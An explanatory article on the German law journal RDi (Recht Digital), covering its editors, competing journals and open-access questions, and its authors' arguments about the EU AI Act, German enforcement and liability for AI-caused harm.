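# RDi (Recht Digital), the German journal of digital law published by C.H. Beck

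## What the journal is, who makes it and who can read it

Recht Digital ("Law, Digital"), which German lawyers cite as RDi, is a law journal on data, artificial intelligence and the digital economy. The Munich publisher C.H. Beck started it in November 2020 and has published it monthly since 2021. Around the time of its first issues, the European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act, on the duties of online intermediaries (December 2020), and the AI Act, a general law on AI systems (April 2021). RDi is in German, and most of it is behind the paywall of beck-online, C.H. Beck's database of statutes, judgments, commentaries and journals.

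### How a German law journal works

Scholars publish their arguments in journals of this kind, and judges, attorneys and company lawyers read them to keep up with court decisions and legislation. An issue typically contains signed articles, the text of recent court decisions and case notes (*Anmerkungen*). A case note is a short signed comment that explains what a court decided and assesses whether it was right. Björn Steinrötter, who holds a chair in civil law, IT law and media law at the University of Potsdam, is one of RDi's editors and regularly writes case notes. *Schriftenverzeichnis* (Steinrötter, 2025), his list of publications, includes twenty of them in various journals. One concerns a 2015 judgment in which the Federal Court of Justice refused compensation under the EU's air passenger rules for a small child who had flown free.

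German lawyers cite RDi by year and page. For example, "Kaulartz/Schmid/Müller-Eising, RDi 2022, 521" refers to an article by Kaulartz, Schmid and Müller-Eising on the metaverse, the idea of shared virtual worlds in which people meet and trade. The article begins on page 521 of the 2022 volume, and page numbers run continuously through all of a year's issues. Under the *Autorenhinweise* (instructions for authors) of RIW, a German journal of international business law, contributors leave out the title and give only the author, journal, year and first page. To cite a particular passage, they add its page after the first one, so "RDi 2022, 521, 524" refers to page 524. Editorials are paged separately in Roman numerals, as in "RDi 6/2024, III".

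Someone with the database open can type in the string and get the article, but no one else can tell from the string what the article is about.

Journals also differ in the length of their articles. Steinrötter lists his articles in "archive journals" separately from those in professional journals (*Fachzeitschriften*), where he includes RDi. One of his archive articles, on digital data in enforcement and insolvency proceedings, is 31 pages long. His two RDi articles from 2021 are seven and ten pages long, and a third, from 2024, is six. A publication list at Universität Passau includes a twelve-page RDi overview of compliance duties under the Digital Services Act. An article of that length can outline a new statute for people who must apply it, but has little room for a full theory of it.

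### Aims and editors

The journal's subtitle is *Zeitschrift zur Digitalisierung in der Rechts- und Wirtschaftspraxis* (journal on digitalisation in legal and business practice), according to the list of abbreviations in Schick (2023), a Cologne dissertation. That scope covers the legal problems that businesses have with digital technology, and can also include the technology that lawyers use themselves.

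Steinrötter has been a co-editor (*Mitherausgeber*) since RDi was founded. German journals give this title to scholars and practitioners who edit while holding another job. He is responsible for data law, artificial intelligence and the digital economy, so the editors evidently divide at least some of the work by subject. This doesn't show whether RDi uses peer review, since an editor in charge of a field could decide on a manuscript alone or send it to outside readers.

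Steinrötter also writes for the journal, and some of that work comes from the Robotics and AI Law Society (RAILS), a German association of scholars founded in 2017. He has sat on its executive board, and its chair is Martin Ebers, who teaches IT law at the University of Tartu in Estonia. The two wrote RDi's June 2024 editorial, on whether the law of smart robots is unknown territory. With three other RAILS members, they also wrote a 2021 critique of the draft AI Act, which RDi published in a German version. The same few people can therefore appear as a learned society, as editors and as authors, which matters when judging how widely German scholars share a view.

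### Its competitors, three of them from the same publisher

RDi entered a crowded field. The oldest of its competitors is *Computer und Recht*, which the Cologne publisher Otto Schmidt has issued since 1985. De Gruyter Brill's *Computer und Recht* page describes four sections, on computer law, telecommunications law, media law and reports, with important decisions in their original wording. Every second month subscribers also get an English-language supplement, *Computer Law Review International*, on solutions from other legal systems. (The description refers to 24 years of publication, so it probably dates from about 2009.)

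C.H. Beck had a journal in this area long before RDi. Universität Heidelberg's catalogue lists it as *Multimedia und Recht* from 1998 to 2019, with a subtitle on information, telecommunications and media law. Since 2020 the journal has gone by its initials, MMR. According to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's library catalogue, its subtitle referred to "IT law and the law of digitalisation" until early 2024 and now refers to the law of digitalisation, the data economy and IT.

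Two more journals appeared in 2021, the year of RDi's first monthly issues. They were ZdiW, a Wolters Kluwer journal on the law of the digital economy, and C.H. Beck's own *Zeitschrift für Digitalisierung und Recht* (ZfDR). The copy of Towfigh and Fecke (2022), in *Die Digitalisierung des Rechts als Herausforderung II*, on Towfigh's website includes a ZdiW cover that labels 2021 as the first volume. A Wolters Kluwer list of subject headings appears to be ZdiW's, because several headings match that cover. The list is arranged by business department and industry: networked production, online trade, finance, human resources, mergers, health, energy and transport. A library at Universität zu Köln holds both ZfDR and *Kommunikation & Recht*, a competitor from 1998.

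In August 2024, C.H. Beck launched KIR, a monthly on artificial intelligence and law. TU Dresden's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Recht* entry includes "technology, politics, society" in the journal's full title. That gave C.H. Beck four journals on digital law in general or AI in particular, not counting its monthly on data protection.

Steinrötter co-edits three of the four: RDi and KIR since their founding, and MMR since 2025. TU Dresden's *JProf. Kaesling* (2025) reports that Kaesling also joined MMR that year and that the editors introduced their new colleagues in the January issue.

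His duties give some idea of how the journals' subjects differ. At RDi he is responsible for three fields, one of which is AI. KIR is entirely about AI, and there he covers a set of sectors: transport and logistics, health and medicine, industry and robotics, and platforms and consumers. An article on diagnostic software would fit most naturally in KIR, and one on access to industrial data in RDi or MMR. Plenty of work fits all three. For example, the article Steinrötter and J. Markert published in RDi in 2024, on what the AI Act requires of data, could also have appeared in KIR because it concerns AI, or in MMR, whose subtitle includes data and IT. The choice of journal matters little to a subscriber who searches the whole database.

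Steinrötter's publication list doesn't suggest that KIR has drawn AI articles away from RDi. The list, which runs to November 2025, includes no KIR articles. He published his two 2025 articles on AI elsewhere, one on the private-law content of the AI Act in a journal of European private law and one on the explainability of AI decisions in an intellectual property journal. But the list also has no RDi article from 2025, and one editor's publications are weak evidence for or against a general shift. Comparing RDi's annual tables of contents from before and after August 2024, alongside KIR's, would show whether there was one.

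### Subscription or open access

The argument for a subscription journal is that attorneys who read an RDi article in beck-online also want the judgment, statute and commentary it relies on in the same place, and subscriptions pay for editing, connecting and updating that material. Authors make some of these connections through their citations. RdA's *Redaktionelle Richtlinien* (2025), the house rules of C.H. Beck's labour law journal, let authors cite a judgment of the EU Court of Justice by its European identifier but also require a parallel citation from a C.H. Beck source. If no journal has printed the decision, authors can cite BeckRS, the publisher's own collection of decisions. RDi's rules may differ in detail. Such citations mainly help readers who have access to the database.

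C.H. Beck also sells tools in addition to the texts. In an interview in FFI (2025), a trade magazine for law firms, Oliver Hofmann cites a user of beck-chat, the publisher's AI research assistant, who saves more than an hour of research a day. The example is promotional and doesn't establish how much time the average user saves, but it suggests that the publisher thinks its customers will pay to save time.

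The opposing argument starts from the fact that a university pays a professor to do research, the professor gives the article to a publisher, and the university's library then buys it back. *Ein wissenschaftliches Kommunikationssystem ohne Verlage* ("A scholarly communication system without publishers", Peukert 2013) discusses the criticism of publishers' exclusive marketing of tax-funded scholarship and considers how the law could make open access the gold standard. Doing without publishers altogether, as the title suggests, is about the most extreme form of this position.

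The argument that publicly funded work should be free to read is strong for a Potsdam professor's analysis of the AI Act. It hardly applies to an attorney who writes an RDi article at the firm's expense, and a journal for practice publishes both. Editing also still costs money under open access, and someone other than the reader has to pay for it. Hürlimann (2019), in a special issue that grew out of a 2018 conference on whether open access in law is a duty or a private matter, joins in thanking the Max Planck Digital Library for the chance to publish the issue openly. A successor volume, *Von Open Access zu Open Science* (Eisentraut and Petras, 2025), is also free to read. Its publisher, Nomos, belongs to the C.H. Beck group, so the group can evidently publish openly when the arrangements suit it. Money slows the move to open access among legal scholars, and so does reputation, because a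 young academic gains more from publishing in a title that appointment committees know.

Section 38(4) of the German Copyright Act allows authors to put certain scholarly articles online twelve months after publication, even if they have given the publisher exclusive rights, as iRights.info's *Federal Constitutional Court* explains. Public money must have covered at least half of the research activity behind the article, the periodical must appear at least twice a year, the author may post only the accepted manuscript, and the posting must serve no commercial purpose. A contract cannot take this right away. RDi is a monthly, so it meets the frequency condition. Lawyers disagree on whether an ordinary university salary counts as public funding in this sense, and an attorney's article will usually fail the funding condition.

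In 2014 the German state of Baden-Württemberg tried to turn the right into a duty by telling its universities to oblige their academics to republish in this way. The University of Konstanz adopted such a rule in December 2015, but its own law department rejected it. According to Löwisch's *Konstanzer Juristenfakultät verweigert sich der Pflicht zur Zweitveröffentlichung* (2016), the lawyers did not oppose open access in principle but wanted each scholar to decide. Universität Konstanz's slides *Pflicht zum Open Access?* (2024) list their constitutional grounds, including academic freedom and property. Seventeen of the university's teachers went to court, according to University of Konstanz's *Can secondary publication rights be compulsory?*, and in 2017 the state's administrative court referred the matter to the Federal Constitutional Court.

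On 24 March 2026, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down Baden-Württemberg's secondary publication duty because only the federal legislature can make copyright law (Bundesverfassungsgericht, *Verfassungswidrigkeit der Zweitveröffentlichungspflicht*, 2026). The court did not rule on whether such a duty would violate academic freedom (summarized in Suber, *Open Access*, 2026), so the federal parliament could still try to impose one. For now, an author may post an RDi manuscript if the conditions of section 38(4) are met, but no law of Baden-Württemberg can force the author to do so.

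C.H. Beck has since begun asking its authors, including scholars, to sign an addendum on AI to their contracts. Verfassungsblog's *Warum ich den KI-Vertragsergänzungen des Beck-Verlags nicht zustimme* (2025) advises scholars not to sign, citing copyright, competition policy and the theory of science. Conference slides from ZBW (2025), the German National Library of Economics, quote a clause in which the author promises that no AI application has created or processed any part of the delivered text, with translations and summaries among the examples. Read literally, that would stop a scholar in Tartu or Vienna from drafting in English and submitting a machine translation into German. A discussion paper on the science news service idw agrees that two problems raised in the blog post remain unsolved: whether universities will have access to AI systems, and who gets paid.

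### Reading RDi from abroad

Under the subscription model, a reader outside Germany has to find a library with beck-online or pay for a database that is valuable mainly for its German judgments and commentaries, which a foreign researcher may never open. Open access would make the journal free to read. The text would still be in German, but readers could run it through translation software.

Until then, the practical way to get an article is through its author. The citation omits the title, so the first step is to find the author's publication list, which most German professors keep on their university page, and match the year and page number. The list may include a link. Steinrötter's entry for the RAILS critique, RDi 2021, 528, links to an English version in the open-access journal *J*, and he describes the German text as a shortened and slightly modified version of it. The English text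 is therefore better for most purposes, though a quotation from it may have no exact counterpart in RDi. The next place to look is a university repository. Potsdam's holds a book chapter by Steinrötter on applying law by statistical methods, and Frankfurt's holds Peukert's paper. Some authors also post articles on their own websites, as Towfigh does with the ZdiW piece. If none of these has the article and it is more than a year old, it is reasonable to email the author for a copy and mention section 38(4).

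An accepted manuscript normally lacks the journal's page numbers, so a reader cannot cite a passage in the usual German legal form without seeing the printed version.

### Signs of influence

RDi is used in at least some German legal research. Less than three years after the journal was founded, Schick's dissertation included it in its list of abbreviations, alongside MMR and the *Neue Juristische Wochenschrift*, Germany's main general law weekly. This shows little more than that one doctoral candidate thought the journal worth listing. Citations in judgments, parliamentary papers, guidance from the bar and the standard commentaries would be stronger evidence of its use.

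Public sources are not enough to measure that influence fairly. Many leading commentaries are in subscription databases such as beck-online, so counting their references to RDi requires paid access. German courts publish only a fraction of their judgments. House rules such as RdA's also skew the figures by requiring authors to add a C.H. Beck source for a decision, whatever that source's merits. And when a journal has printed a court's decision, a reference to that page may credit only the reprint. A useful count for RDi would have to separate these references from those where a judge or commentator takes up an argument that one of its authors made.

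## What its authors argue about the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies directly in every EU member state, and its requirements for an AI system depend mostly on what people use the system for. RDi's authors began writing about the Act in 2021, when it was only a European Commission draft, so some of their objections no longer apply to the law the EU adopted in 2024.

### What the Act contains and when it applies

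Article 5 bans certain practices outright. One is social scoring, which means rating people's conduct and then treating them worse in unrelated contexts.

The Act permits high-risk systems only if they meet strict requirements. Some systems are high-risk because they belong to a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs an outside check under the EU product laws in Annex I. Others are high-risk because they serve a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market, must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works and make human oversight possible. The deployer, who uses it professionally, has fewer duties.

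Article 50 adds transparency duties for more ordinary systems. For example, a chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. A separate chapter, added after the 2021 draft, covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that other companies build their products on.

The EU's institutions reached political agreement on the Act on 9 December 2023, according to the Austrian regulator RTR, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its parts apply in stages:

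| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties and most remaining rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in Annex I products |

The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, which were originally due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027. *KI-Agenten und KI-Verordnung*, a post on the law firm blog Digitalisierung & Recht, gives the regulation's number as (EU) 2026/1744. In December 2026, a German software company must therefore already comply with the bans and the transparency duties, but not yet with the high-risk duties that RDi's authors criticised most.

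### The RDi articles of 2021

Ebers and Steinrötter wrote the RAILS critique (RDi 2021, 528) with Veronica Hoch, Frank Rosenkranz and Hannah Ruschemeier. Ebers, Hoch and colleagues published a longer English version in *The European Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They support the risk-based approach and call the draft a step in the right direction. They mainly object that the draft defined AI so broadly that it would burden harmless software, and that enforcement relied so heavily on companies checking themselves that it would control dangerous software too little.

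Bomhard and Merkle (RDi 2021, 276) discussed the practical effects of the draft AI Act. The RAILS authors cite them on three points, including that the law's territorial reach should depend on where the provider or user is, since a company can easily move a cloud system to another country. Engelhard and Schiemann's *Der EU-Kommissionsvorschlag einer Verordnung für künstliche Intelligenz aus rechts- und kriminalpolitischer Perspektive* (2022) cites Engelmann, Brunotte and Lütkens (RDi 2021, 317) for the point that the regulation would bind providers and professional users, but not private users.

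### How wide the definition should be

The draft Act counted software as AI if its developers had used a method listed in an annex and if it could produce content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people had set. The annex included machine learning, but also logic-based systems, in which programmers write the rules themselves, and statistical approaches in general. Ebers and colleagues objected that this definition covered almost every computer program. They cited Bomhard and Merkle on the resulting legal uncertainty for developers and users.

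They could accept a wide definition of AI for the bans, because social scoring does the same damage whether the software learned its rules or a programmer wrote them. They wanted a narrower one for the high-risk requirements, which the Commission had justified by the special features of machine learning, such as opacity, dependence on data and autonomous behaviour. A simple rule-based program has few or none of those features, so the justification doesn't cover it.

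Ebert and Spiecker genannt Döhmann, in *Die EU als Trendsetter weltweiter KI-Regulierung*, also noticed that the draft covered software that computer scientists would probably not call AI. This troubled them less, because they thought what mattered was how the software might be used. They have a point, since an applicant wrongly rejected by a crude points system is no better off than one rejected by a neural network. But that is an argument for regulating harmful software in general, and the draft was a law on AI.

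Engelhard and Schiemann agreed with the RAILS authors and cited similar complaints by Spindler in *Computer und Recht*, by Roos and Weitz in MMR, and by two industry associations. The objection was therefore common in Germany, so the later change of wording is not evidence that RDi in particular had influence.

The final Article 3(1) contains no list of techniques. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12 adds that the definition should not cover systems that only execute rules defined solely by people. That removes much of the overreach, but some expert systems remain covered because the recital still includes methods that draw inferences from encoded knowledge. According to Digitalisierung & Recht, AI agents, which plan, call up tools and act in other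 systems, also fit the definition almost ideally.

### Lists of uses or case-by-case judgment

A list of uses lets a company know in advance whether the strict rules apply. It also covers trivial software that serves a listed purpose and misses dangerous software that nobody thought to list. Judging each system by its likely harm could avoid both errors, but the company selling the system is often the one that judges it.

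Ebers and colleagues wanted to keep the lists but make them more detailed and easier to extend. The draft let the Commission add new uses only within the areas already in Annex III. Ebers and colleagues wanted the Commission to be able to add entire areas, with public consultation. They also identified gaps in the lists, including insurance premiums, housing and police software that predicts where crimes will happen.

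Annex III now includes pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance. Housing and software that predicts where crimes will occur still have no entries of their own. Adding an entire area still requires new legislation.

The final Act also contains an exception that the Commission's draft lacked. Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed purpose is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. This can apply where the system does one of four things:

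- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, unless a person properly reviews it.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people can never use the exception.

The provider decides whether the exception applies and must document the assessment. The RAILS authors wrote before this rule existed, but they had already objected that the draft gave providers too much discretion over whether their software was AI, whether it was likely to cause harm and how to comply.

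They also objected that providers of most Annex III systems could certify their own compliance, and asked the Commission to consider independent checks for at least some of these systems. They cited as a warning 400,000 defective breast implants that, by their account, the testing company TÜV Rheinland had certified as safe. But TÜV Rheinland was an outside certifier, so the case is at least as much a warning about independent checks. The final Act kept self-certification for every area of Annex III except biometrics, where some providers need certification from an outside body.

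### An example: software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company in Hamburg buys software that reads job applications, scores each applicant on how well they are likely to do the job, and gives the recruiter a ranked list. The recruiter decides whom to invite.

Software that a developer trained on past hiring decisions infers how to score new applicants, so it is an AI system under Article 3(1). A spreadsheet that awards ten points for a degree and five for a second language is not, because the personnel department chose those numbers, though the draft Act might well have covered it.

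The software's purpose is on the list. Point 4 of Annex III covers recruitment, including the filtering of applications and the evaluation of candidates.

The vendor might then rely on Article 6(3) and argue that the ranking only prepares the recruiter's decision. This argument is weak because a recruiter with 400 applications may never open those at the bottom, and it fails anyway under the rule on profiling. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which covers the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. A score for likely job performance clearly meets this definition, so the software is high-risk however carefully the recruiter reads the list.

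Other recruitment software can fall under the exception. Recital 53 mentions turning unstructured data into structured data and detecting duplicate applications as narrow procedural tasks. A tool that only copies names and degrees from CVs into a table would qualify. One that sorts applicants by years of experience is harder to classify, because it puts people in order but arguably doesn't evaluate them. The Commission's guidelines on classification may help with such cases, but in November 2026 they were still a draft dated 19 May, according to Digitalisierung & Recht.

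The company could also use a general-purpose AI agent instead of specialised software to assess the applications. According to the same blog, the company can then become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. Article 25(1)(c) applies this rule to anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Ebers and colleagues had asked for clearer rules on who is responsible when a general-use system is used in a high-risk setting.

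The high-risk duties for recruitment software start on 2 December 2027. Under Article 111, systems on the market before that date are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. The RAILS authors criticised the draft's version of this exemption because it did not account for security risks that arise outside the system while its design stays the same. The Digital Omnibus makes their criticism more important because it gives vendors sixteen more months to sell software that qualifies for the exemption.

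### Whether private bodies should spell out the requirements

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are general, and EU product law usually fills in such requirements with technical standards. Ebers (2022) describes this process in *Standardisierung von KI und IoT*. The law sets essential requirements, and the Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI to work out the details. Once the EU's Official Journal has published references to the standards, a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. A company may comply in another way, but then it has to show that it does.

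Ebers and colleagues accept that standards spread technology quickly and make systems compatible, but they object that standards for AI also involve legal and ethical choices. Suppose the ranking software recommends 30% of the men who apply and 20% of the women. An engineer can measure the gap, but legislators and courts should decide whether it is acceptable and whether the software should aim for equal selection rates or equal accuracy. The authors wanted the Act itself to settle which forms of algorithmic discrimination to prohibit and how providers should reduce bias and explain decisions. Standards bodies would then have worked out the details for particular applications.

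Ebers also wrote an RDi article on standards (RDi 2021, 588). He summarises his objections in English in *Standardizing Artificial Intelligence*: too much power for private organisations, too little democratic control, weak involvement of interest groups and limited review by courts. The last objection needs some qualification, because the EU Court of Justice held in *James Elliott* in 2016 that it can interpret harmonised standards, though interpreting a standard is different from ruling on whether it is lawful.

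The final Article 40 keeps the presumption, extends it to general-purpose models, and requires those who write the standards to seek a balanced representation of interests. Under Article 41, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications" in certain cases, including where standards deal inadequately with fundamental rights. The draft already had a version of that power. On the main point, the law still works the way the RAILS authors opposed.

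The Commission requested the standards before the Act was law. The annexes to its request to CEN and CENELEC, *Anhänge des Durchführungsbeschlusses der Kommission über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023), list risk management and the quality of data sets first. The standards were late, and the Commission gave their absence as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The RAILS authors had worried about the quality and legitimacy of private rule-making. The delay revealed a more practical dependence, because the EU postponed part of its own law while it waited for technical committees.

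The draft Act required data for training and testing to be free of errors. Ebers and colleagues, citing Bomhard and Merkle, considered this practically impossible and added that some privacy techniques deliberately insert small errors into data so that nobody can identify individuals. The legislators later changed the text, and the final Article 10(3) requires data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible". Steinrötter and Markert wrote about the Act's data requirements in 2024 (RDi 2024, 400).

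### What rights affected people should have

The RAILS authors considered the lack of individual rights one of the draft's most important faults. People affected by an AI system could neither complain to a supervisory authority nor sue the provider or user for breaking the rules. The provider of software that ranks job applicants had to make its output understandable to the employer, but nobody had to explain anything to the applicants.

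The draft AI Act was modelled on product safety law, which controls what manufacturers sell and leaves claims by injured people to other laws, including those on liability. Ebers and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the Act is also meant to protect fundamental rights, and that the draft gave people no remedy when a breach affected theirs. They recommend a duty to explain AI-based decisions to the people concerned.

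The final Act contains two provisions of this kind. Article 85 lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the market surveillance authority, the body that checks whether systems comply. Under Article 86, a deployer that bases a decision on the output of a system in Annex III (except those for critical infrastructure) must, on request, explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected applicant could ask the Hamburg company how much the ranking counted.

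Neither article gives the applicant a right to the job or to damages. An authority must take complaints into account in its work, but Article 85 doesn't entitle the complainant to a particular outcome. Steinrötter evidently remained dissatisfied, as he called the Act's private-law content "meagre and diffuse" in the title of his 2025 paper on it.

The Digital Omnibus also means that a job applicant turned down in December 2026 probably cannot rely on Article 86. The article is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, but it depends on that chapter's classification rules, which do not yet apply to Annex III. In the meantime, the GDPR may help because it gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions, though an employer may answer that the recruiter, not the software, decided.

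### Who enforces the Act in Germany

Germany passed its implementing law, the KI-MIG, in July 2026. The law entered into force on 29 July and made the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for networks such as energy and telecommunications, the main market surveillance authority (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The regulator's responsibilities include AI used to manage workers, so it would normally supervise the Hamburg company's software. Ebers and colleagues had recommended data protection authorities for this role because these authorities already enforce the GDPR against AI systems that use personal data.

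Other authorities supervise AI in the fields they already regulate. Product regulators cover AI in products, and the financial regulator BaFin covers AI directly connected to regulated financial business. The Bundesnetzagentur probably remains responsible for a bank's recruitment software, since hiring staff is not a financial service. Media regulators in the federal states supervise AI in journalism and advertising.

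The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) creates a separate chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur for AI in policing, border control, justice and elections. Under section 4, the chamber takes no instructions and reports to the federal parliament every year. Its three members are the agency's president and vice-presidents, so it is independent of the government but not of the agency's leadership. Oversight is more lenient for federal tax authorities. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that their AI breaks the rules, it needs the finance ministry's agreement to act, and if the two cannot agree in time, the ministry takes over the case.

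A rejected applicant can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur without first working out which authority is responsible. Under section 8 of the KI-MIG, the agency passes the complaint on where necessary and normally tells the complainant which authority has it. The section covers any breach of the AI Act, which should include an employer's refusal to give an explanation once Article 86 can apply. The consumer group Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband wanted clarity on this, and put the supervisors' responsibility for the right to an explanation first among the detailed points in its comments on the bill, *Verbraucher:innen bei KI-Aufsicht berücksichtigen!* (2026).

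The RAILS authors had warned that enforcement by national authorities would produce uneven protection across the EU, as it had under the GDPR. Germany could have a similar problem internally, because each of the 16 federal states decides who supervises AI in its public bodies. If a state ministry used the ranking software, the responsible authority would depend on that state's law. In *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt*, the industry association Bitkom warns of a patchwork if the states do not work together. The states may delegate the task to the Bundesnetzagentur, and the KI-MIG provides for a coordination centre there to promote consistent answers to legal questions that span several fields.

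## What its authors argue about liability for AI and the duties of platforms

The AI Act leaves damages to other laws, so an injured person in Germany has to rely on the Civil Code or on product liability law, which changes on 9 December 2026. Much of the free-to-read German debate is outside RDi, though the journal's writers and editors took part in some of it.

### Why fault is hard to prove

Under section 823(1) of the Civil Code, anyone who intentionally or negligently injures another person's body, health or property must pay for the damage. The injured person normally has to prove the injury, the other side's fault and the causal link between them.

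Suppose a delivery robot on a pavement in Leipzig hits a pedestrian at dusk and breaks her wrist. One company built the robot and trained the model that recognises obstacles, and another operates the robot. The model failed to detect her because nearly all its training images showed people in daylight.

A person hit by a robot can easily prove that it hit her. To hold the operator liable, she would have to show carelessness, such as skipped maintenance, and there may have been none. She has a better chance against the manufacturer. Since a 1968 judgment on a poultry vaccine, German courts have required a manufacturer to disprove fault once the injured person proves that a defect arising in its area of responsibility caused the damage. The Product Liability Act of 1989 doesn't require fault at all. But under both rules she must prove the defect, and the manufacturer holds the evidence, which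 consists of training data and test records. German civil procedure has no general duty to hand such material to an opponent before trial. Even a full copy of the model might not help, since engineers often can't tell why a neural network failed to recognise a particular person.

European lawmakers have considered three ways to help her. They differ in whom she would sue and what she would have to prove:

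| Rules | Whom she sues | What she must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Section 823 as it stands | Operator or manufacturer | Injury, causation and fault (against the manufacturer, a defect instead of fault) |
| AI Liability Directive (proposed 2022, withdrawn) | Operator or manufacturer | Injury, a breach of duty, and that the robot's failure to stop caused the injury |
| European Parliament's proposal (2020, never law) | Operator | Injury, and that the robot caused it |
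| Product Liability Directive (2024) | Mainly the manufacturer | Injury, defect and causation, but courts can presume the last two |

### Easing the proof of fault

The AI Liability Directive would have kept fault liability and made fault easier to prove. The European Commission stated in *Fragen und Antworten* (2022) that it wanted people harmed by AI to receive the same compensation as people harmed in other ways.

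The proposal had two main tools, disclosure of evidence and a presumption of causality. If the robot's software counted as a high-risk system and the pedestrian had first made her claim plausible, a court could order the manufacturer to disclose evidence about the software. That evidence might show that the training data fell short of the AI Act's requirements, and that breach would count as fault. If the breach had probably influenced the robot's failure to stop, the court would presume that it had caused the failure. The pedestrian would still have to prove that the failure caused her injury, and the manufacturer could rebut the presumption by showing that a model trained on better data would also have failed to detect her.

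This approach is attractive because a company that has done everything properly doesn't pay. It could also cover harm that product liability leaves out, such as discrimination by recruitment software, and it fits into national fault rules without replacing them. But the pedestrian gets nothing if nobody broke a duty, however badly the robot behaved.

Bomhard, who had earlier written about the draft AI Act with Merkle, discussed the AI Liability Directive with Siglmüller in RDi in 2022, the year the Commission proposed it (RDi 2022, 506). Their position isn't clear from the citation alone. Outside RDi, Hacker (2022) calls the Commission's two liability proposals "half-hearted" in *The European AI Liability Directives* and stresses how closely they are tied to the AI Act. Gerhard Wagner, a Berlin tort scholar, wrote an article on the AI Liability Directive in the *JuristenZeitung* whose title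 translates as "much smoke, little fire".

### Making operators liable without fault

In a resolution of 20 October 2020, the European Parliament proposed that operators of high-risk AI systems should pay for the harm these systems cause, even if the operators had done nothing wrong. The resolution predates the AI Act and used "high-risk" in a different sense. An annex would have listed systems that can cause random harm beyond what people can reasonably expect.

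If the annex had included delivery robots, only force majeure would have excused the operator, even if it proved that it was careful or that the robot acted autonomously. The Parliament would have capped compensation for death or injury at €2 million and required operators to carry insurance. For other AI systems, it would have kept fault liability but required operators to disprove their fault.

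The operator decides where and when the robot runs, earns money from it and can insure the risk. Under strict liability, the court doesn't need to examine the model, so a lawsuit over a broken wrist stays affordable. Strict liability also affects how many robots a company uses. Under fault liability, a careful operator pays nothing for accidents that care cannot prevent, so it has little financial reason to keep robots off crowded pavements.

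German law already applies this reasoning to cars, whose keepers are liable without fault. The rule has traditionally exempted vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h, including e-scooters, and this exemption would cover most pavement robots. Hausding (2026), in *Regelung für Schadensersatzansprüche bei Unfällen mit E-Rollern*, describes a government bill that would extend keeper liability to e-scooters to make claims easier. The bill is due for a vote on 9 July 2026.

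One objection is that the operator may be a small grocer who rents the robot and cannot improve its model. The Parliament partly answered this by also covering "backend" operators, who continuously supply data and support. A harder objection to answer is that the rule could favour human couriers even if robots injured fewer people, because a courier on a cargo bike who breaks someone's wrist owes damages only if careless.

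Open sources link no RDi author to the Parliament's proposal, either for or against.

### Making manufacturers liable for defects

Under the Product Liability Directive, liability depends on whether the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, regardless of how careful the manufacturer was. Software counts as a product whether it comes with a device or runs in the cloud. Most German commentators already read the old law this way, as Clemens Danda notes in the introduction to *Neue europäische Produkthaftung*, an open-access volume by Ebers, Gsell and colleagues (2025).

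The volume has close links to RDi. It grew out of a 2024 Munich conference that RAILS helped to organise, and Steinrötter co-edits the series in which it appeared. But it is not an RDi publication and shows only what some people connected with the journal think.

The pedestrian would start with Article 9. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a witness statement and a hospital report. The manufacturer must then disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The useful documents would be the tests in poor light and a description of the training images.

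Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with her but tells the court to presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- She shows that the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- She shows that an obvious malfunction caused the injury during ordinary use. A robot that drives into a pedestrian on a clear pavement may well qualify.

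Once the defect is established, the court also presumes causation if the injury is typical of such a defect.

Article 10(4) of the directive covers cases where the manufacturer discloses everything but experts still cannot explain the accident. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for the pedestrian, she only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and the court must then presume them. The directive gives no percentage for "likely", so judges will have to decide how much evidence is enough.

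The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence is unlikely to succeed here, because developers have long known that models perform badly in conditions missing from their training data. The pedestrian would therefore probably win a case that she could easily lose under section 823. But the directive doesn't make the delivery company liable merely for operating the robot. If the cause was the company's decision to send out a robot that wasn't defective in heavy snow, she would again have to prove fault.

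Wagner thought far more of this reform than of the AI Liability Directive. The subtitle of *Produkthaftung für das digitale Zeitalter* (Wagner 2023) calls the Commission's proposal a "Paukenschlag" (roughly, a bombshell) from Brussels.

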